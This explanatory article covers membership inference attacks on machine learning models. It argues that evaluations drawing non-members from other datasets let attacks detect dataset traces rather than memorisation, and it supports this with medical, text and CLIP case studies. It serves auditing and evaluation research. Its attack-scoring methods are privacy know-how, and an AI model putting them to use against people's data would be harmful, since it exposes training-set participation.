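# Dataset shortcuts in membership inference, and whether non-members from other datasets remove them

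## What membership inference measures and why the comparison group matters

A membership inference attack is a procedure for guessing, from a machine learning model's behaviour, whether a given record or person was in its training data, the collection of examples the model learned from. Records or people in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the attack for machine learning, in a setting where the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, as any customer of an online prediction service can.

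An attacker might use membership inference to learn something private about a person, and an auditor might use it to find out how much a model reveals about the people in its training data. Measuring how often the guesses are right requires non-members to compare with the members, and the result depends heavily on which non-members are chosen. If every member comes from one hospital and every non-member from another, an attack that detects the hospital's recording equipment can do as well as one that recognises its patients.

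### Why being in a training set can be sensitive

The attacker usually has the record already, so a successful attack reveals only that the record was in the dataset. That may be harmless if the dataset was drawn from the general population, but it can amount to a diagnosis if the dataset covers a narrow group. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model, trained only on cancer patients, that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) audited models of the electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*. They note that membership may also show which institution a person visited or which study they joined.

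Geneticists encountered the problem earlier. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to detect one person's DNA in a mixture even when it made up less than 0.1% of the total. The same method worked, in principle, on the summary statistics of a medical study. In response, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust closed public access even to aggregate genotype frequencies from studies they had funded, as Church, Heeney and colleagues recount in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (2009).

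The episode also gave an early warning about comparison groups. Homer and colleagues had tested only people who were in one of their two DNA pools, so their results did not show how often the method would wrongly flag people in neither. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, tested such people at a threshold that should have wrongly flagged 5% of them. The method flagged 69% of 200 people from the same breast cancer study as the pools, about 95% of 90 Americans of European descent from a different project, and all 90 Yoruba participants. Correlations between genetic markers explain part of the excess. The rate rose from group to group because the populations differed, and those differences outweighed the small effect that one person has on a pool.

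### How an attack turns behaviour into a score

A membership inference attack gives each record a membership score, which is higher when the record looks more like a member. The attacker then picks a threshold and labels every record that scores above it a member. The simple scores all rely on the assumption that training pushes a model to do well on its training examples, so unusually good performance on a record suggests that the record is a member.

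The simplest membership score is the negative of the loss, which measures how wrong a model's output is and which training is designed to reduce. A classifier's loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

Many medical models learn without labels, so they need other scores. A masked autoencoder is a model that receives a signal with parts blanked out and learns to fill in the gaps. Here the score is the reconstruction error, again with the sign flipped: blank out part of the recording, let the model fill it in, and take the mean squared difference between the filling and the original. A single random mask might happen to fall on an easy stretch, so Wang and colleagues average over eight fixed masks:

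score(x) = −(1/K) Σₖ MSEₖ(x, x̂ₖ), with K = 8,

where x̂ₖ is the model's reconstruction of x under mask k.

The third score suits contrastive encoders. An encoder converts an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Contrastive training uses two altered copies of each input, made for example by cropping an image in two ways or shifting a signal slightly, and trains the encoder to give the copies similar embeddings and different inputs dissimilar ones. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *EncoderMI*, reasoned that an overfitted encoder will give two altered copies more similar embeddings if the original was in its training data. The score is the similarity of the two embeddings, usually the cosine of the angle between them, averaged over several pairs of copies.

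All of these scores also depend on how easy the record is. A clean, regular heartbeat is easy to reconstruct whether or not the model has trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that attacks without a per-record adjustment cannot reliably separate easy non-members from hard members. The likelihood-ratio attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes that adjustment by training many extra models, some with the record and some without, and checking which group's losses the observed loss resembles more. Without such an adjustment, any difference in difficulty between members and non-members will affect the scores.

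### Measuring success

Take ten made-up records, five members and five non-members, in order of score:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The member scores higher in 20 of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs here, so the AUC is 0.80.

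The attacker needs a threshold above which to call someone a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members above it. An attacker who tolerates no false positives must set the threshold above 0.80, which catches two of the five members, for a true-positive rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 0%. Allowing one false positive lets the threshold drop to 0.55, and the rates rise to 80% and 20%. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines attacker advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for guessing, 0.40 at the strict threshold and 0.60 at the looser one.

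These measures can give very different results for the same attack. If the top non-member's score rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the AUC falls only to 0.72, but the true-positive rate with no false positives falls from 40% to 0%. Carlini and colleagues found a real case of this with an image classifier. The simple loss attack was good at identifying non-members and guessed membership correctly 60% of the time. But it was useless for identifying members. Only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, though this is where its guesses of membership should have been most reliable.

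Researchers now usually report the true-positive rate at a low fixed false-positive rate, often 1%. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) treats positive findings as accusations and argues that an attack with decent average performance is no good for auditing if most of those accusations are wrong. Suppose 100 people out of 10,000 were in a training set. An attack with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% correctly identifies 80 of them and wrongly flags 1,980 others. Even with rates of 40% and 1%, it correctly identifies 40 and wrongly flags 99.

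Measuring performance at low false-positive rates also requires many non-members. With only 20, a single false positive is already a rate of 5%, so there is very little evidence behind a result reported at a 1% rate.

### Records and people

A person often contributes many records. Wang and colleagues cut ECG recordings into ten-second windows that start every five seconds, so a day of recording yields about 17,000 windows. Record-level membership means that a particular window, scan or passage was used in training. The privacy question is about person-level membership, which means that at least one of a person's records was used.

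Turning scores for individual windows or records into a score for a person requires a rule for combining them. Wang and colleagues score up to 2,000 windows per person and average the 50 highest, reasoning that signs of membership may appear in a few distinctive stretches of signal. They also try feeding the mean, standard deviation, maximum and 90th percentile of a person's window scores to a small classifier. Knolle and colleagues measure how vulnerable each record is and take the maximum over a patient's records, since identifying one record is enough to identify the patient.

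Such rules can favour people with more data. Fifty windows are the top 2.5% of 2,000 but the top 12.5% of 400, so two people with the same spread of window scores will get different person-level scores if one was recorded for longer, a difference unrelated to training. Windows from the same person also overlap and resemble one another, so the sample size that matters is the number of people, not the number of windows.

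### The random-split experiment

Yeom and colleagues set out the standard experiment in a form close to this:

1. Draw a training set at random from a population and train the model on it.
2. Flip a fair coin.
3. On heads, pick a record at random from the training set. On tails, draw a fresh record from the same population.
4. Give the attacker the record and access to the model, and ask how the coin landed.

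Any particular record is equally likely to turn up whether the coin lands heads or tails, so by Bayes' rule the record alone leaves the odds of membership at even. Even if it comes from an old machine or an unusual patient, such records are just as common among members as among non-members. Any success rate above half must therefore come from the model's output, which is why an auditor can say that the model leaks.

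Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, compare membership inference evaluation to a randomised drug trial. Each record has two possible scores, one from a model trained with it and one from a model trained without it. Memorisation is the change in score caused by including the record. A single model gives only one of the two scores, but when training records are chosen at random, the average gap between members' and non-members' scores estimates the average effect of inclusion.

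In practice, an auditor trains the model on a random half of one dataset and keeps the other half as same-source non-members, meaning people or records from the same dataset that were not used in training. If the question is whether a person's data was used in training, the split has to be by person, because someone with half their windows in the training set is still a member.

Researchers can check whether a split is random. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a classifier to guess membership from word counts, without querying the language model. On random splits of the Pile, a large public text collection, its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55 across seven subsets, which is about what guessing gives. In a small dataset, though, a random split can produce groups that differ by chance, and with a dozen people per side the difference may be large.

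### Three ways to run an evaluation

Evaluations differ in how much of this randomness they keep. Even and colleagues sort them by the number of training runs they require.

A multi-run evaluation trains many models and randomises membership in each. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients, so roughly 100 models were trained with any given record and 100 without it. This shows how well membership can be inferred for each record separately, but it is too expensive for models that cost millions to train.

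A one-run evaluation trains a single model and flips a separate coin for each audited record to decide whether to include it in the training data. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) guess "in" for the records with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and abstain on the rest. They use the method to test differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. In its pure form, the guarantee limits the chance of guessing each coin correctly to e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or 73% when ε is 1. If the guesses are correct clearly more often than that, the guarantee is false. Records in a single run interfere with each other, because adding one changes the model that scores all the others. Even and colleagues show that averages over the audited records remain trustworthy if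 no single record influences the model much.

Some models allow a similar test after training has finished. *CheckMIABench* (2026) uses language models with a known, shuffled training order and takes a copy of the model saved partway through training. The members are text from before that point, and the non-members are text from after it. Because the order was shuffled, text is assigned to the two groups at random, as it would be by a coin flip.

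In a zero-run evaluation, the auditor receives a finished model and assembles lists of known members and known non-members, without having randomly assigned records to either group. Non-members from the same source as the training data are often unavailable. Developers of commercial language models rarely disclose their training data, let alone a random portion that they held back, so auditors use text published after the model's cutoff date. Medical datasets are small, and developers tend to train on nearly everyone in them. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for using cross-dataset non-members, people from ECG datasets other than the one the model was trained on.

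Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that there is a more basic problem with testing finished models. An accuser needs to know the false-positive rate, which is the chance that a model trained without this particular record would still get flagged. Estimating it means retraining the model without the record, which an outsider cannot do. Using other records to estimate the rate can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model that has never trained on a certain photo still has a 50% chance of a near-zero loss on it, while every substitute photo always gets a high loss. For a test that flags low losses, the estimated false-positive rate would be zero, but the true rate would be 50%.

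An experiment by Even and colleagues shows how much the choice of non-members can change a result. They fine-tuned a small language model on half of a set of White House press statement titles from the Biden administration. With the other half as non-members, a loss-based attack had an AUC of about 0.6. When they kept the model, members and attack the same but used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members, the AUC rose above 0.95.

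## How an attack can recognise the dataset instead of the person

When the members of an evaluation come from one dataset and the non-members from others, an attack may be detecting the dataset and not the person. The argument has three premises:

1. Records carry traces of the dataset they come from.
2. In the evaluation, a record's dataset determines whether it is a member.
3. The membership score responds to those traces.

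An attack can succeed against a model that has memorised nobody if membership is tied to the dataset, the datasets have recognisable traces, and the attack's score responds to those traces. Success under these conditions therefore does not show memorisation. The model may still have memorised people, but the evaluation cannot be used to establish whether it has. Taking non-members from other datasets creates the first condition by design, and there is plenty of evidence for the second. The third depends on the particular score, model and datasets, so it is the condition that someone defending such a result could most easily dispute.

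### Datasets are easy to recognise

The usual way to test this is to train a classifier to name the dataset that a record came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 photographs from each of 12 object recognition datasets and tested it on other images from the same datasets. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Some of that accuracy reflected the datasets' different purposes, since some had more street scenes and others more single objects. But when they used only cropped images of cars from five of the datasets, the classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The cars differed between datasets, with mostly side views in one and a lot of racing cars in another.

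Newer image datasets are much larger and more varied, but neural networks can still tell them apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network on a million images from each of three web-scale collections. It identified the correct collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Across all 20 combinations of three datasets from a set of six, accuracy was always above 62%, and it was above 80% in 16 of them. A network with 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4% on the original three.

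As a control, Liu and He drew their "datasets" at random from a single collection. A classifier could then do the task only by memorising which subset each image was in, and that doesn't help with new images. Splitting members and non-members at random protects a membership inference evaluation for the same reason.

It is less clear what the networks are using to tell the datasets apart. Liu and He found that the features their network had learned were also of some use for recognising objects, which suggests that it was using the content of the images. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that it was mostly using traces of resizing. They found it odd that a 7,000-parameter network easily beat people, who averaged 45.4% on the same task. The original image sizes differ between the three collections, and resizing an image to 224 × 224 pixels leaves traces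 that depend on its original size.

To test whether networks can recognise a dataset from traces of resizing, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated textures with no content and ran them through three networks trained on the real collections. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of 1,000 textures made at 100 × 100 pixels to a collection where that size is common. They assigned 49% to 57% of the textures made at 640 × 640 pixels to another collection, where that size is typical. In a second test, shrinking every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224 cut accuracy on the real images from about 85% to about 70%, which is still twice what guessing gives. Resizing traces may not explain the whole drop, because shrinking also destroys real detail.

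They also grouped the images by features from a model built to capture content, without using the collection labels. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of images, which they take as evidence that the content barely differs. However, a linear classifier trained on the same features identified an image's collection correctly 67% of the time, so the features contained a fair amount of information about the source.

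A membership inference attack can recognise the dataset from either the content of its images or the traces left by resizing. An auditor can try to remove resizing traces by processing the images, but no processing will fix a difference in content, such as one dataset having more racing cars than another.

### Medical datasets and their devices

Medical datasets are recognisable too. *Learning to Unlearn* (Ashraf, Khan and colleagues, 2018) used four brain-MRI studies of cognitive health, three of which were phases of the same research programme. Each scan was reduced to 78 features, one per brain region, which should discard much of the fine texture that a scanner leaves in an image. A simple classifier still identified the right study 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

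These studies had different participants as well as different scans, so the result does not isolate the effect of the equipment. *Name that manufacturer* (Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues, 2020) came closer. The researchers collected 782 head CT scans from two hospitals, half from General Electric (GE) scanners and half from Siemens scanners, and kept the patients' ages and genders similar between the halves. A small network trained to identify the manufacturer was right for 98% to 99% of the test scans and never mistook a Siemens scan for a GE one.

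ECG datasets look at least as easy to tell apart. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify which of five sources a recording came from. Three sources were Chinese, one was American and one was mostly German. The network was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. Differences in sampling rate cannot be the main explanation, because nearly all the recordings had the same original rate.

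However, the network could also have used several other clues. It received each patient's age and sex along with the signal. The preprocessing padded short recordings with zeros, which reveals how long they were. The patients' conditions also differed between sources. Of the 8,473 recordings with atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder, 8,060 came from a single source.

Wang and colleagues used five ECG datasets that differ more than these do. They passed all of them through the same preprocessing, but identical processing does not make different recordings alike. Several kinds of acquisition artefact, meaning a trace left by the device, settings, site or processing, could survive it:

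- Native sampling rate. The recorders took 128 samples a second in one dataset and 1,000 in another, and Wang and colleagues converted everything to 250. A signal can only contain frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so the slower recordings have nothing above 64 Hz, and conversion does not put anything there. The faster ones can have content up to 125 Hz after conversion. An empty band above 64 Hz therefore points to the slower recorder.
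- Resampling. The conversion estimates new samples from the old ones, and the errors it makes form a pattern that depends on the original rate. This is the one-dimensional version of resizing an image. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder might detect it.
- Filters. Recorders remove slow drift and high-frequency noise, and manufacturers choose different cut-offs. Some recorders also remove interference from the mains supply. Where it remains, it is at 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America.
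- Gain. Recorders differ in how much they amplify the signal and how finely they digitise it. Wang and colleagues rescale each recording to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. That cancels a constant difference in amplification, but it does not restore detail lost to coarse rounding or to clipping at the top of the recorder's range.
- Electrode placement. Each ECG lead records the heart from a different angle, which changes the shape of the heartbeat. Wang and colleagues take lead II where a recording has it and another lead where it does not, so the angle can vary with the dataset.

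The recordings also last 30 minutes in one dataset and about a day in the others, which affects how many windows can be taken from each person's recording. The people also differ, with heart failure patients in one dataset and people with high blood pressure in another. A dataset shortcut is any cue, from the machine or the patient, that reveals which dataset a record came from and so predicts membership without memorisation.

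### When the dataset determines membership

Recognising a dataset doesn't help an attack if that dataset is equally common among members and non-members. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, however, every member comes from the training dataset and every non-member from one of the other datasets. An attack that identified the dataset perfectly would therefore have an AUC of 1 without querying the model.

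A well-known failure in medical AI involved the same design. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these networks were trained on data in which all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. They called this near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

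DeGrave and colleagues built a similar dataset from 408 positive images, taken from a public repository of images from publications and websites, and about 112,000 negative images from a single American hospital. Networks trained on it did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Using simpler networks or a stricter definition of a positive case did not help.

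DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues the networks used. X-rays carry a marker showing which side is left or right, and its style differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image moved the networks' predictions in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The networks probably used some real signs of disease too, but the researchers conclude that these accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

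If "has COVID-19" is replaced with "is a member", this becomes an evaluation with cross-dataset non-members. Two further findings carry over:

- More similar sources did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset with positives and negatives from the same region of Spain, published by the same research team. Networks trained on it also did well on their own sources and badly elsewhere.
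- Good performance on outside data does not rule out shortcuts. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in new datasets as well as old ones. If such a cue goes with the diagnosis in both places, the shortcut keeps working.

This problem can also affect evaluations where the groups differ less obviously. *FiMMIA* (2025) describes tests of recent text and image benchmarks using blind attacks, which are classifiers that guess membership from the data without querying the model. Members and non-members differed severely in most of the benchmarks.

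### Whether the score responds

The COVID-19 networks were trained on labelled examples from both sources, so they were likely to learn whatever separated the two. A simple membership inference attack, by contrast, only computes a loss or a reconstruction error and uses no labels for which dataset an example came from. Even if datasets are recognisable, this score may not be sensitive to the differences between them.

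An attack could be sensitive to the dataset because some datasets are easier to reconstruct than others. Records from a dataset of clean, regular ECGs will have better reconstruction scores, and so look more like members, even if none of them are.

A model also adapts to its training dataset as a whole. A masked autoencoder trained only on recordings from one device can learn that device's noise and filtering and use them to fill in gaps. This helps it reconstruct any recording from that device, including recordings of people whose data was never used in training.

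The CT study by Biondetti and colleagues has an example of this adaptation. They inserted artificial spheres resembling tumours into half of their head scans and trained networks to identify which scans had one. On the easiest version of the task, networks trained only on GE scans were right for 98.6% of new GE scans but only 83.3% of Siemens scans. On the hardest version, the figures were 88.1% and 67.9%. An attack that takes good performance as a sign of membership would therefore have tended to pick out the GE patients, although none of the test scans had been in the training data.

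Encoders trained without labels can also retain information about which dataset an image came from. Liu and He trained one on a mix of images from several datasets, without dataset labels, then froze it and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings. The classifier identified the correct dataset 78% of the time. An attacker with access to embeddings could use the same information.

One of Wang and colleagues' attacks seems especially likely to do so. It averages the embeddings of a person's windows and measures the distance to the five nearest known members:

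score(person) = −(1/5) Σ ‖z − zⱼ‖,

where z is the person's average embedding and the zⱼ are those of the five nearest known members. These known members are other people from the training dataset. The attack therefore measures how much someone resembles the rest of the dataset, and a person held out of training could resemble it just as much.

The most direct test is to change only the non-members and keep the model, the members and the attack the same. When Even and colleagues did this with the press statement titles, the AUC rose sharply. They also tested an image classifier whose members were 90% clean images and 10% noisy ones. A loss-based attack had an AUC of about 0.65 against non-members from the same mixture, and about 0.72 against non-members that were 90% noisy. The members and non-members both included clean and noisy images, so a difference in proportions was enough to inflate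 the AUC.

How much a shortcut helps an attack varies a lot, and a classifier's accuracy at guessing the dataset does not predict it, because the classifier may find a trace that has no influence on a model's loss. High accuracy shows only how much a shortcut could help.

### Splitting the score gap

In theory, the effect of a shortcut can be separated from the effect of memorisation. Let Y(1) be a record's membership score if the record is in the training data, and Y(0) its score if it is left out and the rest of the training data stays the same. If the question is whether a person is a member, all of that person's records are included or left out together. Let E_M be an average over the kinds of record found among the members, and E_N an average over the kinds found among the non-members.

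Members were in the training data, so the auditor sees their Y(1). Non-members were not, so the auditor sees their Y(0). The observed gap between the average scores is

gap = E_M[Y(1)] − E_N[Y(0)].

Now subtract and add E_M[Y(0)], the average score that the members would have had if they had been left out:

gap = E_M[Y(1) − Y(0)] + (E_M[Y(0)] − E_N[Y(0)]).

The average in front is the memorisation term, the effect of including a record in training. The difference in brackets is the shift term, which compares how the two kinds of record score when neither has been used in training.

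The shift term is zero on average when members and non-members are split at random, but it can be any size when the non-members come from another dataset. The auditor observes only the sum of the two terms, and more data from the same datasets cannot separate them. Separating them requires an estimate of E_M[Y(0)], the average score the members would have had if the model had not been trained on them. The most direct estimate is the average score of non-members from the same source as the members.

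A model's adaptation to a device belongs in the shift term, even though training caused it. Y(0) is the score from a model trained on everyone else in the dataset, so it already reflects what the model learned about the device from their records. The memorisation term includes only the effect of training on one record, or one person's records.

### A worked example

Suppose scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 2.2 for members, 2.0 for same-source non-members and 0 for people from other datasets. Memorisation accounts for 0.2 of the 2.2 gap between members and people from other datasets, and the shift between datasets accounts for the other 2.0.

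When two such distributions have means d apart, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The AUC is 0.94 when the non-members are people from other datasets (d = 2.2), but 0.56, not much better than guessing, when they come from the same source as the members (d = 0.2).

The true-positive rate is just as misleading. At a threshold of 2.33, the attack flags 45% of members and only 1% of people from other datasets, but it also flags 37% of the same-source non-members. If 500 of a hospital's 1,000 patients were in the training data, the attack would flag about 225 of them and 186 of the others, so only 55% of the patients it flagged would be members. Reducing the false-positive rate among same-source non-members to 1% would require a threshold of 4.33, at which the attack would flag only 1.7% of members.

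In genetics, a false-positive rate failed to carry over from one group to another. The method of Homer and colleagues checks, at each genetic marker, whether a person's DNA is closer to the frequencies in a pool of DNA than to those in a reference population. Someone whose ancestry is closer to the pool's can therefore look like a contributor without being one. This helps to explain why Braun and colleagues found false-positive rates far above the intended 5%.

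The table below compares the example with two variations.

| Case | Mean, members | Mean, same-source non-members | Mean, other datasets | Memorisation term | Shift term | AUC against other datasets | AUC against same-source non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight memorisation, large shift | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| No memorisation, large shift | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
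| Strong memorisation, negative shift | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Removing all the memorisation lowers the AUC against non-members from other datasets only from 0.94 to 0.92, so an auditor would probably report the same thing in either case.

A negative shift causes the opposite error. Recordings from the other datasets are easier for the model, so the people in them score as high as the members. The AUC is 0.50, which makes the model look safe, but an attacker who compared members with non-members from the same dataset would get an AUC of 0.76.

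A result with cross-dataset non-members can safely be treated as an upper limit on memorisation only if the shift term is known not to be negative. It could be negative, because a model does not always do best on the kind of data it trained on. On the medium version of the sphere task, Biondetti and colleagues' networks trained only on Siemens scans were right for 78% of new Siemens scans and 84% of GE scans. With only 81 test scans from each manufacturer, that is a difference of about five scans, and it reversed on the hardest version. If the difference were real, an attack on those networks with GE patients as non-members would understate what they had memorised.

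## Evidence that reported attacks were detecting dataset differences

Researchers can check a published evaluation for dataset shortcuts by running a blind attack, which never queries the model. They train it on some of the labelled members and non-members and test it on the rest. If its AUC is clearly above 0.5, the members and non-members differ in ways that can be detected without the model.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) requires comparisons to pass this check before using them in its own audits of language models. The six comparisons with members and non-members from different text collections all failed, with blind AUCs of about 0.95. In comparisons that used a single collection, the blind AUC was between 0.48 and 0.54.

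### Eight evaluation sets for text and image models

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, ran blind attacks on eight evaluation sets that other researchers had built for large models trained on web data. They looked only at text, even where the records also contained images, and they kept the methods simple:

- Date detection. Extract every date in a text and guess "member" if they all fall before a cutoff. Few texts give specific dates in the future, so a text that mentions June 2023 probably dates from then or later.
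- Bag of words. Count the words in each text, ignoring their order, and train a classifier on 80% of the texts to guess membership from the counts. The other 20% are for testing.
- Rare words. For each word or short phrase, divide the share of members that contain it by the share of non-members that do. Pick the phrase with the highest ratio, then the next, and so on. Guess "member" for any new text that contains one of them. This method suits low false-positive rates, because it makes few guesses of membership but confident ones.

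The table compares the best blind attack on each set with the best published attack that could query a model. arXiv is a site where researchers post papers, and Project Gutenberg is an online library of old books.

| Evaluation set | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 on | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
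| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | Articles from before March 2020 | Articles from after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | All papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
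| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Images with English captions | Images with captions translated into English | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books added before February 2019 | Books added later | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

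Dates alone identified 52.3% of members on WikiMIA, more than the best attack on a model did. For the larger arXiv set, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule identified 10.6% of members with no false positives.

The Project Gutenberg set shows how small the difference can be. Its creators restricted both groups to books published between 1850 and 1910, so the age of the writing did little to separate them. But the library had changed the format of the preface it adds to each book, including a web link that went from ".htm" to ".html". With the prefaces removed, the blind attack still identified 16.6% of members, close to the 18.8% for the best attack on a model.

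On three of the sets, the blind attack won by less than one percentage point. The comparison also slightly favours blind attacks, since they learn from labelled members and many attacks on models do not. Neither point matters much for whether the evaluations are sound, because a blind attack only has to do better than guessing to show that members and non-members differ.

### A set built to remove the differences

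LAION-MI is the most instructive of the eight because Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues knew about the problem and worked hard to avoid it. In *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023), they set out to audit the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had no held-out training data. They took members from its training set, a collection of web images with English captions. For non-members, they used images from the same web crawl with captions machine-translated into English from other languages. They discarded the candidate non-members that looked like duplicates of training images, about 75% of the total.

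A simple classifier could still tell the two groups' captions apart with 90% accuracy. So Dubiński and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the groups, kept only the members it mistook for non-members, and repeated this with new classifiers for three rounds. They went through about 5 million images to find 40,000 suitable members. By the end, a classifier did little better than guessing.

Das and colleagues could still identify some members after the filtering by looking for unusual characters. About 0.3% of the members' captions contained a non-breaking space, which the translation model could not produce. Some also contained stray Russian letters, which were much rarer in the translated captions. Combining many such character sequences identified 8.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The filter had made the groups similar on average but did not remove the unusual captions,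 which can determine the result at a low false-positive rate.

*FiMMIA* ran a blind attack on the images in LAION-MI instead of the captions. It identified 1.11% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing would identify 1%. Checking only the images would therefore have missed any differences between member and non-member captions.

Two blind attacks can also get different results on the same images. One part of VL-MIA, a benchmark for models that process both images and text, has web images as members and images from the generator DALL-E as non-members. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on embeddings from a general-purpose vision model and got an AUC of 0.729. *FiMMIA* used simpler image statistics, such as texture and frequency content, and got 0.999. A low blind AUC therefore shows only that the attack did not detect a difference with the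 features it used.

But non-members from another dataset are sometimes hard to tell apart from members. Miyamoto and colleagues built a replacement for VL-MIA and took some of its non-members from a second web crawl of about the same age as the training data. Their embedding classifier had AUCs of 0.554 and 0.583 on the parts that used this crawl, and 0.515 on a part where members and non-members came from the same dataset. Published attacks did about as well as guessing on the new benchmark, though an earlier study had reported AUCs of up to 0.82 on VL-MIA.

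### CLIP with pooled and matched non-members

CLIP models have two encoders, one for images and one for text. Training makes each image's embedding similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023) used this similarity as a membership score in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*. They attacked public CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, which contains 400 million captioned web images. Because the models had trained on all of LAION-400M, the researchers pooled non-members from CC12M, CC3M and COCO. They argued that a real attacker might also compare data from different sources, and they removed any pairs that appeared among both the members and the non-members.

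The similarity score had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.79, depending on the model. A stronger version, the weakly supervised attack, reached 0.92 to 0.94. It assumes that the attacker already knows some non-members. The attack treats any other pair with unusually high similarity as a probable member, then trains a classifier to separate the probable members from the known non-members using their embeddings. In the experiments, the known non-members came from the same three datasets as the non-members in the test (CC12M, CC3M and COCO), so the classifier could have learned what those datasets look like.

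*Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* (Gomez, 2026) repeated this evaluation and added a blind attack that used only the words in the captions and reached an AUC of 0.984. Gomez then built a matched test from CommonPool, a web collection whose records come in shuffled batches. Gomez set aside 26 batches and trained a model of the same design on about 400 million of the remaining pairs. Members and non-members had therefore gone through the same processing and differed only by chance.

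These are the results for the model design that the two evaluations share:

| Attack | AUC, pooled non-members | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | AUC, matched non-members | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, captions only | 0.984 | 96.0% | 0.501 | 1.0% |
| Similarity | 0.759 | 7.6% | 0.511 | 1.1% |
| Similarity, with altered copies of the image | 0.790 | 9.2% | 0.513 | 1.0% |
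| Weakly supervised | 0.935 | 73.8% | 0.501 | 0.9% |
| Dropout | 0.983 | 90.3% | 0.526 | 0.6% |
| Loss and gradient | 0.888 | 83.7% | 0.535 | 1.8% |

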